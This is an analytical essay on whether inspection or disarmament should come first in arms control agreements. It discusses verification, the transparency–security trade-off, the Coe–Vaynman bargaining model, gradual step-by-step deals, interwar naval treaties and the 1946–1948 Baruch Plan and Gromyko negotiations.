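# Inspection First or Disarmament First: The Sequencing Dilemma in Arms Control

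## What the dispute over inspection and disarmament is about

Arms control, in the widest sense, is cooperation between rival states to limit, reduce or give up weapons. Any such agreement has to settle whether inspectors go in while the weapons are still there or only afterwards, to confirm that they are gone. Governments have argued over that order since 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union began to negotiate over the atomic bomb.

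*Arms inspection* by Finkelstein (1962) opens with the two sides' Cold War slogans. The Western powers wanted "no more disarmament than there is control", meaning inspection, and the Soviet Union wanted "no more control than there is disarmament". Clemens writes in the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* that Washington wanted inspection first and disarmament later, while Moscow wanted disarmament first and inspection "later, if ever". A document released by the NRO, the US spy satellite agency, describes much the same standoff in the talks from 1946 to 1970, but adds that Moscow did not always refuse early inspection.

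The demands for inspection first and disarmament first both come from a fear of carrying out one's own part of an agreement and then seeing the other side refuse to do the same. The leading power, meaning the side with the advantage that an agreement would limit or remove, fears that it will scrap its weapons and then be refused inspections. The lagging power, which lacks that advantage and often relies on secrecy for protection, fears that it will let inspectors in, reveal its weaknesses, and then see the other side keep its weapons.

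Secrecy mattered more to Russia than to the United States. Russia usually trailed its Western rivals in military technology and wealth, Clemens writes, and its rulers used a closed society to hide both weaknesses and assets. The United States had fewer secrets to lose, so inspection threatened it less. But open societies have feared inspectors too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that Britain resisted inspection between the world wars because it would have exposed British military weaknesses, and Finkelstein doubted that even the United States would easily accept inspectors who might learn industrial secrets.

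Some of the dispute was probably tactical. Finkelstein suspected that both superpowers sometimes chose to argue about inspection because they were unwilling to negotiate over what to cut. He also cites the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, who held that the real disagreement in 1952, and from 1954 to 1957, was about the size of the reductions. A government that insists on inspection first or disarmament first may therefore be protecting itself, or it may not want an agreement.

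### The basic terms

Verification means gathering evidence and judging from it whether a party is keeping an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes verification from monitoring, which is only the gathering of evidence. For example, a camera can monitor a site, but someone has to decide whether its pictures show a violation.

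Some of the evidence comes from national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that a state can use without entering the other's territory. On-site inspection sends people to the site for a limited time. Inspectors can look under a roof, which a satellite can't, but they also see things unrelated to the agreement. A team that visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. Negotiators can reduce it with managed access, rules that let inspectors check compliance while the host covers unrelated equipment with shrouds or switches off certain computers.

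Breakout is a rapid move from compliance to a prohibited capability. A state can do it openly, by expelling inspectors and restarting production, or it can prepare in secret and reveal the result too late for others to respond. Verification therefore depends partly on speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has treated a treaty as effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. If a hidden factory needs one year to produce a usable arsenal, inspectors who take two years to find it have failed that test.

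### What an agreement has to put in order

Negotiators usually have four kinds of event to arrange: declarations, inspections, limits or destruction, and rewards.

In a declaration, a state lists its military holdings and often their locations. The opening figures are the baseline against which the parties measure every later change, so if they are false, the later measurements will be wrong too. UNIDIR gives the example of a treaty that starts from 35,000 troops and requires a 10 per cent cut each year for five years. If the state really has 45,000, it can make every cut on schedule and still keep 10,000 undeclared soldiers. Under some treaties, the parties simply accept each other's figures. Others provide for a baseline inspection, a first visit to check the declared holdings. Declaring missile sites is a risk even before inspections begin, because an adversary can use the list to choose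 targets.

Inspections continue in several forms after the baseline. Routine visits follow a schedule. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. This is the most contentious kind because the request implies an accusation. Negotiators can therefore introduce some kinds of inspection early and leave others for later. A lagging power might accept visits to declared factories in the first year but still refuse challenge inspections at its military bases.

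The word "disarmament" brings to mind limits on weapons and their destruction, which range from a freeze at existing levels to the scrapping of a whole class of weapon. Limits and destruction place different burdens on inspectors. Finkelstein points out that when a state promises to destroy a fixed number of tanks, inspectors need only watch it happen, because the tanks are then gone. A promise to stay under a ceiling requires continued checking.

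Rewards are benefits a state receives for disarming, other than matching cuts by the other side. They can include money, security promises or relief from economic sanctions. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States helped to fund and reward disarmament in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. According to *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021), the nuclear deal with Iran included a way to withdraw the reward, called snapback, which would restore the lifted sanctions if the other parties judged that Iran had broken the deal.

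A government can reverse some of these steps much more easily than others. It can reimpose sanctions fairly quickly, at least on paper, but it may need years to rebuild a destroyed missile force. It cannot make a rival forget the location of a bunker, although it may be able to move the contents. Much of the argument over sequence is about who has to make the irreversible move early.

### Four possible orders

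Suppose the leading power has 100 missiles and the lagging power has 20. The lagging power's missiles are safe mainly because nobody outside the country knows where they are. The two agree to reduce to 10 each, with inspectors to check that they do.

Under inspection first, inspectors visit the sites in both countries before either scraps any weapons. If the leading power then withdraws, it still has 100 missiles and now knows where to aim them. The lagging power has also learned some locations, but it can do much less with them because it has only 20 missiles. If the lagging power withdraws instead, the leading power has given up no weapons and may have learned something useful.

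Disarming before inspection shifts the risk to the leading power. Suppose it scraps 90 missiles and the lagging power announces that it has scrapped 10. If the lagging power then refuses to admit inspectors, the leading power has 10 missiles left and cannot verify how many its rival has. The rival might have 10, might have kept all 20, or might have had 40 from the start. If the leading power stops early instead, the lagging power may be down to 10 missiles, but it has not revealed its secrets to inspectors.

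A simultaneous exchange, in which inspections and destruction begin on the same day, can still favor one side because the two take different amounts of time. Inspectors might visit 20 sites in a few weeks, while destroying 90 missiles could take years. If the deal broke down after three months, the leading power might still have 80 missiles and know the location of every site, so the exchange would in practice have been inspection first. It could instead become disarmament first if destruction went quickly and the inspectorate took a year to hire and train its staff.

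The remaining possibility is to alternate. The leading power scraps ten missiles, the lagging power opens two sites to inspection, the leading power scraps ten more, and so on. Diplomats call this action for action. If one side stops, the other has lost only about one step. Finkelstein saw this advantage in the American disarmament plan of 1962, under which both superpowers would have cut their major weapons by 30 per cent over three years, in annual steps of 10 per cent. He calculated that a country would risk a disadvantage of less than 10 per cent in any one year if the other failed to do its part, and he thought both could tolerate that.

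The steps become riskier as disarmament proceeds, however. Ten hidden missiles hardly matter when each side has hundreds, but they double a side's force when each is supposed to have only ten. Finkelstein concluded that the advantage of cheating grows as the totals fall, so very rigorous inspection would probably become essential near the end even if the early stages could do without it. Alternating steps therefore postpone the hardest exchange but do not remove it. He reports that some accepted this delay because they thought the important thing was to start, and experience might build confidence or make the later controls unnecessary. Others replied that states which would one day need rigorous inspection should prove their commitment by accepting it at the outset. He left the question open, and it probably could not have been settled in advance, since the answer depends on whether early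 steps change how rivals see each other.

### Who has to give up the weapons

In 1946 the United States was the strongest state and the only one with atomic bombs, and it was the one under pressure to disarm. The Soviet Union proposed destroying all the bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, while the United States wanted a working control system before it gave up any.

Which country is the leading power can vary within an agreement, because a country can lead in one weapon and lag in another. The American plan of 1962 was based on the assumption that the United States was ahead in nuclear arms and the Soviet Union in conventional ones, so each would have been the leading power for part of the agreement. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003) observe in *Coming to Terms with Security*, the lexicon that accompanies UNIDIR's handbook, that governments usually prefer to limit the arms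 in which others have the advantage. Stronger states can also use agreements to stay ahead. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives the example of the naval treaties between the world wars, in which the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own.

In later nonproliferation deals, which aim to keep more states from acquiring nuclear and similar weapons, the stronger powers demand that the weaker state disarm while they keep their own arsenals. In return, they mostly offer relief from pressure, such as an end to sanctions. The terms "leading" and "lagging" fit these cases awkwardly, because the side that is weaker overall holds the capability the deal would remove.

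The weaker state then has to take both dangerous steps itself, giving up the weapon and letting the inspectors in. If the other side stops at that point, the weaker state has lost its protection and its secrets while the sanctions remain. Iraq was in roughly this position after the Gulf War of 1991. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to exploit them in its efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The stronger side fears that it will lift the sanctions and later discover that the programme survived in secret.

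### Disarmament and arms control

Tulliu and Schmalberger distinguish disarmament from arms control. Disarmament reduces military capabilities or bans a category of weapon that states already have. Arms control, in this narrower sense, constrains weapons and how states deploy them, but it need not reduce their number. A treaty that caps each side at its present 1,000 missiles is arms control but not disarmament. Clemens explains that the Russian word *kontrol* means only checking or counting, so Soviet diplomats during the Cold War took "arms control" to mean that the West wanted to count their weapons without giving up its own.

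A cap on weapons can often work with less inspection than a ban, because a little cheating under a cap changes little. If each side may keep 1,000 missiles, 50 hidden ones add 5 per cent to the cheater's arsenal, but if neither side may keep any, those 50 give the cheater a monopoly. Inspectors under the cap could miss all 50 and still meet the American standard, which requires them to detect only militarily significant violations.

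UNIDIR holds that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because finding a single weapon proves a violation of a ban. Under a limit, that weapon might be a permitted one, and inspectors have to count everything that remains before they can tell. Moscow objected to this count. Soviet negotiators would let inspectors watch weapons being destroyed, which they called control of disarmament, but they denounced checking what was left, or "control over armaments", as legalised espionage.

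Both points are right, and which matters more depends on the weapon. Finding a single banned weapon proves a violation, while missing one is more tolerable under a cap. For items that are small and easy to move or hide, a cap may need more intrusive inspection than a ban would. States can do much of the counting by satellite for items as large as missile silos, and Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered arms that each side could monitor on its own. Where such monitoring works, the dispute over sequence matters much less, because the leading power can start checking before anyone signs and the lagging power does not have to admit inspectors.

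## Why each side wants the other to move first

Outside monitoring does not work for every weapon. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to determine when two hostile states can limit arms by watching each other from outside, when they need inspectors, and when they can't make a deal at all. The model explains both the leading power's fear of hidden weapons and the lagging power's fear of what inspectors will learn.

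### A model of arming and monitoring

Two states disagree over something they could divide, such as territory or influence. One can build new arms, and the other monitors it. (In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both can arm and both monitor.) In each period, the monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a division. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides in secret whether to invest in new arms. A successful investment becomes known at once, because the state wants to use its new strength to demand a better division. An investment that has not yet succeeded stays secret unless the monitoring state detects it.

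Under a deal, the arming state does not invest, and in return it gets a more generous division. If the monitoring state catches it cheating, the reward stops and the two go back to the war or arms race they would have had anyway. A deal without inspectors is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where

- δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that both states give to the next period compared with the present one;
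- λ is the chance that one period's investment produces the new arms;
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not succeeded;
- k is the cost of investing for one period;
- W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the new arms;
- V is what it would get if the deal collapsed before then;
- S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding a war or an arms race.

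The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from the new arms minus their cost. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the largest reward the monitoring state could offer, and the term in square brackets is the probability that the cheating is revealed, either because it succeeds or because the monitoring state detects it.

For example, suppose everything in dispute is worth 10. Without a deal the two states would fight, and the monitoring state could expect 6.5 from the war and the arming state 0.5. The war would destroy the other 3, so S = 3. With its new arms the arming state could expect 5.5, so W − V = 5. Let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2 and k = 0.1. The right side is 0.8. If spies and satellites would detect one investment in ten (τ = 0.1), the left side is 0.756, so the arming state gains by cheating and there is no deal. If they would detect three in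 ten (τ = 0.3), the left side rises to 1.188 and a deal is possible. The two sides are equal when τ is about 0.12, so monitoring that misses most cheating in any one period can still deter it.

Where outside monitoring falls short, inspectors can raise τ. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, the monitoring state would see any cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. In the model, therefore, fear of cheating alone does not explain why states fail to agree.

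### How inspection can make a deal unsafe

The obstacle is the transparency–security trade-off, which in the model means that inspections also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. Suppose inspectors raise τ from 0.1 to 0.3, but their findings raise the monitoring state's expected result from 6.5 to 8, while the arming state's stays at 0.5. The monitoring state will now keep the deal only if it gets at least 8 of the 10. That leaves less to offer the arming state, and S falls from 3 to 1.5. The left side of the condition drops to 0.594, below the 0.8 needed for a deal, even though detection is three times as good as before. If the monitoring state's expected result rose above about 8.6, even perfect detection would not make a deal possible.

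Coe and Vaynman call this a commitment problem. The monitoring state can promise not to exploit what its inspectors see, but once it has that information it may do better by attacking. So a lagging power has reason to refuse inspectors even if it intends to comply, and a refusal is weak evidence of cheating. In their model, a state without a deal stays closed even though its rival already knows it is arming, because it wants to protect its prospects in a war.

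The leading power has secrets to protect too. In 1951 the CIA estimated what each superpower would gain if inspectors verified a count of both sides' forces. According to documents that Coe and Vaynman collected, the agency expected the United States to learn more about general conditions, because Soviet society was closed, but thought Moscow would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. It recommended limits on inspection to protect American secrets, although it believed only unrestricted inspection could force full Soviet disclosure.

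The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what inspectors have to look at and who owns the sites. Plants that make plutonium or enriched uranium for bombs are large, few and slow, and inspectors can check them without going near an army base. Turning the material into a weapon is a small job that a state could do at many bases and disguise as ordinary explosives testing, so verifying a ban on that step would require far more intrusive visits. Inspectors may also discover far more military secrets at a military factory in a closed country than at a civilian firm in a country with a free press.

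Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extended the idea to 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an outsider can tell the military version of each from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and they see more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. Drones and cyber weapons have both problems, and states have reached almost no agreements on such technologies. Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart but have few uses, which helps to explain why states have accepted intensive nuclear inspections. Long-range missiles present comparatively little of either problem, and states have limited them repeatedly.

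### The naval treaties between the world wars

The period between the world wars is a fairly good test of the theory, because the same powers tried to limit several kinds of arms at once. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships but did not provide for inspectors. These ships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. It accepted that spies would miss a small excess in tonnage but expected a large one to be discovered.

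Air and land forces were much harder to judge from outside. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly in a crisis. Inspectors could probably have kept track of both. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and Coe and Vaynman found that the British and French governments both thought the system had worked. France insisted on inspection in any wider agreement.

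Britain refused. Its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain wanted to hide this from France, among others. It had promised under the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw how little Britain had. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. The powers limited neither air nor land forces.

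One rival explanation is that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for it in the British and American records. The governments could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive. But warships and aircraft differed in other ways. Battleships were extremely expensive, for example, so governments had more to save by limiting them. The comparison therefore fits the theory well but does not rule out other explanations. The naval limits lasted until the mid-1930s, when Japan abandoned them after political change at home, even though compliance was easy to monitor.

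According to Coe and Vaynman, the Cold War superpowers likewise accepted inspectors at their missile sites only after devising procedures that protected other secrets.

### Who decides how much verification is enough

In the model, the military stakes determine how much monitoring a deal needs. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher looks instead at the politics inside each government. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) asked why governments had agreed on verification for some accords and not others. In a later book, *The Politics of Verification*, she argues that the assumptions behind American policy shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered stable limits on nuclear testing. Interests and ideas divide people within states as well as between them, so a treaty needs a coalition behind it, and what counts as adequate verification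 is a compromise the coalition can accept.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is so troublesome only because inspection is dangerous. If inspectors learned nothing beyond whether a state was complying, each government could accept whatever level of inspection the other country's hawks demanded, and the argument would be over. In their appendix, they treat hawks and doves as disagreeing about how likely cheating is and how much damage it would do. In the earlier example, if doves put W − V at 5, they need a τ of about 0.12, while hawks who put it at 8 need about 0.37. A treaty that offered 0.3 would satisfy the doves, but the hawks would vote against it.

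This reply works if the hawks have a standard that inspection could meet. Some may not, because a demand for verification can be a tactic to prevent an agreement, as both Finkelstein and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, suspected. Even Coe and Vaynman note that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad. An article on AI agreements in War on the Rocks points out that whenever negotiators limit inspection to protect secrets, domestic opponents can use the remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance.

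Gallagher is probably right that domestic politics can block a deal that both militaries could accept. But domestic politics alone seems unlikely to explain why the same governments limited battleships but not aircraft.

### Dividing the bargain into small steps

If neither side will risk the whole exchange, they may still risk part of it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the other not paying. If they divide the million into many small contributions and take turns, as in action for action, neither ever risks more than one small contribution. Schelling also thought that rivals could practise on minor issues, to show each other that they understood the long-term value of good faith before they took on a major one.

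Each step has to be small enough that the other side would gain no more by pocketing it and giving nothing in return than it would lose in future cooperation. Suppose each future period of cooperation is worth b to a state, discounted by a factor of δ per period, and the state loses all of those periods if it breaks the deal. The future is then worth δb + δ²b + δ³b + ..., or δb/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the limit on the gain from any one step is 4.5. If a full set of inspections would give the leading power intelligence worth 6, the lagging power can't safely allow them all at once, but it might allow them in two rounds worth 3 each. If the leading power's military advantage is worth 10 to its rival, the leading power has to give it up in at least three steps, because two steps of 5 would each exceed the limit.

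*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) finds that cooperation must be gradual when its steps are irreversible, and gives disarmament as an example. A state that has destroyed complex weapons cannot easily rebuild them to punish cheating. It can only withhold further cuts, so it must always have some left to make. Cooperation therefore keeps growing but never reaches its limit, which is usually below what would be best for both sides. In one of the paper's examples, full cooperation is 1, but the best path the two sides can sustain starts at 0.4 and rises toward 0.8.

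A known last step can also keep disarmament from starting. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) studied players who take turns giving up some of their ability to harm each other. If both know which step is the last, the player due to take it has nothing more to gain and refuses. The other player foresees this and refuses the step before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so nobody disarms. Their solution is to toss a coin after each step to decide whether disarmament continues, so no player ever knows that a step is the last. Diplomacy often involves this kind of uncertainty, but a plan to abolish a weapon has an obvious final step.

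Martin and Schlag (2019), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, argue that the last step should be easy for the side that takes it and valuable to the other. Their example is a ferryman who carries a passenger across a river, collects the whole fare at the dock, and only then lets the passenger off the boat. He loses almost nothing by letting the passenger off, so the passenger can trust him to do it. They advise making the steps smaller towards the end, when each side has less to lose by stopping. Other economists recommend small steps at the beginning. *One Step at a Time* (2020), a study of gradual cooperation, summarises work by Watson in which partners who are free to walk away start small and raise the stakes over time. It also reviews an experiment in which starting small worked best but cooperation was still low once the stakes rose. A deal could follow both recommendations by beginning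 and ending with small steps and putting the large ones in the middle, but a small ending is difficult in disarmament because the last few weapons matter most.

Small steps also fail if the benefits of cooperation end when the steps do. The limit of 4.5 depends on a benefit of 0.5 in every future period. If the benefit is instead a payment for each step, and only two payments remain, those payments are worth just 0.855, and a step worth 3 is no longer safe. Lasting benefits, such as lower military spending, sustain a deal better than payments that run out.

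Some secrets can't be divided. If a lagging power's survival depends on the location of one command bunker, a single visit reveals the whole secret. By contrast, *Disarmament Games with Resource*, a follow-up to the work of Deng and Conitzer, shows that players can reach every desirable outcome when they can give up a resource in fractions.

Secrets differ from contributions to the Red Cross even when they can be divided, because information cannot be taken back and may have military value only when someone uses it. In the calculation above, two rounds of inspection brought separate gains of 3. But the leading power can save what it learns in the first round, then break the deal after the second and use everything at once, for a gain of 6, which exceeds the limit of 4.5. Splitting the inspections protects the lagging power only if the early information goes out of date before the later information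 arrives, for example because the lagging power moves its missiles between visits.

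## The Baruch Plan and the Gromyko counterproposal, 1946 to 1949

Governments agreed to control the atomic bomb in stages before they had defined the stages. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy that would work "by separate stages", each meant to build confidence for the next. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet Union accepted this wording in December mainly because the Western powers agreed in return to tie the commission closely to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The General Assembly set up the commission in January 1946. By the end of the year its members were deadlocked over the stages and the veto.

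### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. Its technical consultants, under David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, followed the lead of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants itself. They did not want to rely on inspectors to police nationally run atomic plants, because most of the work needed for peaceful atomic energy is also needed for a bomb. Under their proposal, it would be a violation for anyone else to run a dangerous plant, so inspectors would not have to judge the owner's intentions.

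In their first draft, the consultants wrote almost nothing about how to get from an American monopoly to this system. Acheson's committee insisted that they add a section on the transition. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up their monopoly in one step, he argued, the Soviets would be ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted explicit stages to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Wu reports that the consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the plan but feared that someone else would write the section if they refused.

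*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published in March 1946, held that the logic of the plan fixed only one early step. The Authority had to gain control of raw materials before it could do much else. The report left the rest to negotiation, including when the United States would hand over its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, its laboratory at Los Alamos and its stock of bombs. According to the report, the timing of these steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked.

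The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also reassured Washington about the risk. It estimated that the disclosures needed to start the system might shorten a rival's bomb programme by a year or so, or perhaps not at all, and that the American monopoly would fade within five to twenty years anyway. Atomic plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, so if the plan broke down, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

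This was a sensible precaution for the leading power, but a Soviet official could read the same passage as a warning. If the plan failed halfway, the Soviet Union would already have opened its mines to foreign surveyors, and the United States would still have its bombs. Acheson offered little more reassurance in his covering letter, where he wrote that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs "at some stage", but not necessarily when the Authority opened.

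### Baruch's terms

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, in the speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept most of the consultants' design. The Authority would own or manage all atomic activities "potentially dangerous to world security" and would license and inspect the rest. It would control the production of material for bombs, own what the plants produced, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Its staff would need freedom of access, partly to check that nobody was mining uranium in secret.

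The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. But Baruch required governments first to agree on an adequate control system, put it "into effective operation" and set up punishments for violations. He gave no date, leaving the treaty to fix the stages, or at least a method for moving from one to the next. The Americans would yield control of their own activities as each stage required.

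His delegation never proposed a time for outlawing atomic weapons. Wu found that in a later memorandum the Americans said only that the treaty should specify one. The Western majority on the commission eventually agreed that the weapons would be eliminated once the safeguards in operation "clearly signify to the world" that every participating state was secure. The commission would decide when each stage was complete, and because the United States could normally count on a majority there, friendly states would decide when it had to disarm.

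Baruch's stages therefore fell short of action for action. The United States would release information as the work advanced, but the survey of every country's uranium came near the beginning and the largest American concession near the end.

Baruch himself added the provision for punishment. A country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, he said, but once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against that government. Baruch wanted them to give up the veto for atomic violations, because the time available would be "all too short for extended discussion".

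Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed this. They regarded the plan as a warning system that would let other states see a plant being seized and go to war before the first bombs were ready. Baruch thought a warning was too little protection.

### Gromyko's draft convention

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a convention of eight articles. Its members would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop producing and storing them, and to destroy all finished and unfinished ones within three months of the convention taking effect. They would have six months to pass laws punishing violators. The convention would take effect once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including the Council's five permanent members, had ratified it.

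The draft did not provide for inspectors, declarations of stocks or a body to confirm that states had destroyed their weapons. In a separate resolution, Gromyko proposed a committee to study ways of ensuring compliance, including sanctions. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he said that governments should consider such measures only after they had carried out the ban. The United States would therefore have had to give up its bombs before any means of ensuring compliance had been agreed.

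The lack of inspectors in Gromyko's draft is odd from the Soviet side too. If Moscow feared American bombs, it had good reason to want someone to watch their destruction, since the Americans could otherwise have hidden some. Perhaps Moscow expected to learn the truth from its spies or the American press, or perhaps it wrote the draft mainly to influence public opinion.

The ban would not have made the two countries equal either, because it covered weapons but left the United States with its plants and the knowledge of how to use them. If the agreement had collapsed a year later, the United States could have resumed production, whereas the Soviet Union had not yet made its first bomb.

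Other delegates objected that promises alone had failed before. The press report *Soviet's Proposal* records that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed weapons that states had banned and then used anyway, going back to poisoned wells.

### Whether Moscow refused all inspection

A common summary of these talks, that the Americans offered inspection and the Soviets refused it, is close to the truth for the summer of 1946. In July, Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". In August, according to the press report *Atomic Energy Control*, he called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated and argued that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control.

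By autumn, the Soviet position had begun to change. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through Stalin's papers. On 12 October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Moscow's case was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day, Molotov presented a four-point disarmament proposal that did not mention control, and the Americans attacked the omission.

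On 7 November Molotov cabled Stalin to suggest a fifth point, a permanent system of international control with "special inspection bodies" under the Security Council. Stalin approved it two days later, commenting only that inspectors for atomic energy should be separate from those for ordinary arms reductions, because the atomic ones would be permanent.

The cables show that Stalin was willing to propose inspection. They are weaker evidence that he would have admitted inspectors, because Molotov attributed the change to American criticism, and offering inspection required little of Moscow while agreement was a long way off.

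The new position did not produce an agreement that year. In October, the commission's scientific committee had found no technical reason to think effective control was impossible. Its Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because they rested on incomplete information, most of it American. As the lagging power, the Soviet Union was in effect being asked to judge a control system by facts that the United States had chosen to release. At the end of December, the commission approved its first report, based largely on the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Baruch then resigned.

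On 11 June 1947, the Soviet Union finally submitted a control plan of its own. An International Control Commission would send its own inspectors on periodic visits to uranium mines and atomic plants. They could enter any enterprise that mined, produced, stored or used atomic materials, weigh and analyse those materials, and demand explanations from governments. They could also carry out special inspections when they suspected a violation of the ban. States would keep their own plants. The commission could recommend action against a violator, but the Security Council would decide, so the veto would apply.

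The Western majority considered the Soviet plan inadequate. It wanted the Authority to own and run dangerous plants, with inspectors always present, while Moscow accepted only periodic visits. Wu quotes the American view that the plan was "concerned chiefly with bookkeeping and reports". The majority also complained that the plan "virtually ignored" secret plants. This was too harsh, because the plan allowed special inspections, but the Soviet text did not explain how inspectors would come to suspect an unreported plant. The majority's own 1947 report provided for ground and aerial surveys and set rules for searches.

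One Soviet amendment of 1947 might have narrowed the dispute. It would have let the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", which suggests that Moscow did not insist on a veto over every inspection. Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations on whom Wu relies, thought the Americans missed a chance to find out what "appropriate" meant.

By mid-1947 the Soviet Union was refusing international ownership, resident inspectors and any control that came before a ban, but offering fairly intrusive inspection. The objections it raised from 1955 to 1964, to Open Skies and in the general disarmament talks, concerned different proposals and do not show that the 1947 offer was empty.

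### The offer to do both at once

The control plan did not settle whether the ban or control would come first. The Soviets still wanted one convention to ban the bomb and another to establish control, and they conceded that signing the first would not guarantee the second. In 1947 the two sides could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The majority wanted to dismantle the bombs and put the nuclear fuel to peaceful use. The Soviet amendment called only for destruction, although the Soviets agreed that the fuel should be kept. The American delegate said that the danger lay in the fuel, so the real question was who would control it. The Soviet delegate replied that he could not discuss control apart from destruction.

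The commission reported in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse. That autumn, at the General Assembly in Paris, the Soviet Union changed its terms and proposed that the two conventions be signed together and take effect at the same time.

On paper, this was a large concession, since Moscow had spent two years insisting that the ban come first. The United Nations' *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Meeting* (1948) records several early reactions from a debate on 4 October. Dmitry Manuilsky of Soviet Ukraine said the offer had lifted the committee out of its rut. Benegal Rau of India saw almost no difference between the Soviet draft and a Canadian one that endorsed the majority's plan, provided that the Canadian draft was also intended to have the commission go on to draft a treaty.

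The Western majority still refused, and its best reason was that the bombs would have been eliminated much faster than control could be set up. Manuilsky himself cited a State Department publication, *Policy at the Crossroads*, which warned that the United States would lose its main weapon, its nuclear fuel and its technical lead within thirty days. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had expected international control to take years to become fully operational. For Washington, the simultaneous offer therefore still amounted to disarmament first.

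Sweden's position is good evidence that a government could accept the new Soviet timing and still reject the Soviet treaty. Rickard Sandler, whose country had no seat on the atomic commission, agreed with Moscow that prohibition and control should come into force together. But he thought the Soviet control plan was too weak and preferred to work from the majority's.

The delegate from New Zealand said the agreement had to bind open and closed countries alike, a problem that neither inspecting first nor disarming first would solve. He added that Moscow had given no assurance that an adequate control convention would follow even if the Americans destroyed every bomb first.

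Some of Moscow's allies also made the concession look less firm. In the United Nations' *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948), the Yugoslav delegate praised the simultaneous conventions as "logical, simple and coherent", but he also said that existing weapons must be destroyed first and that nobody could have confidence in a control agency until then. Moscow had expelled Yugoslavia from the Soviet bloc's organisation that summer, so he did not speak for the Soviet Union, but a Western listener could reasonably wonder how much the Soviet position had changed.

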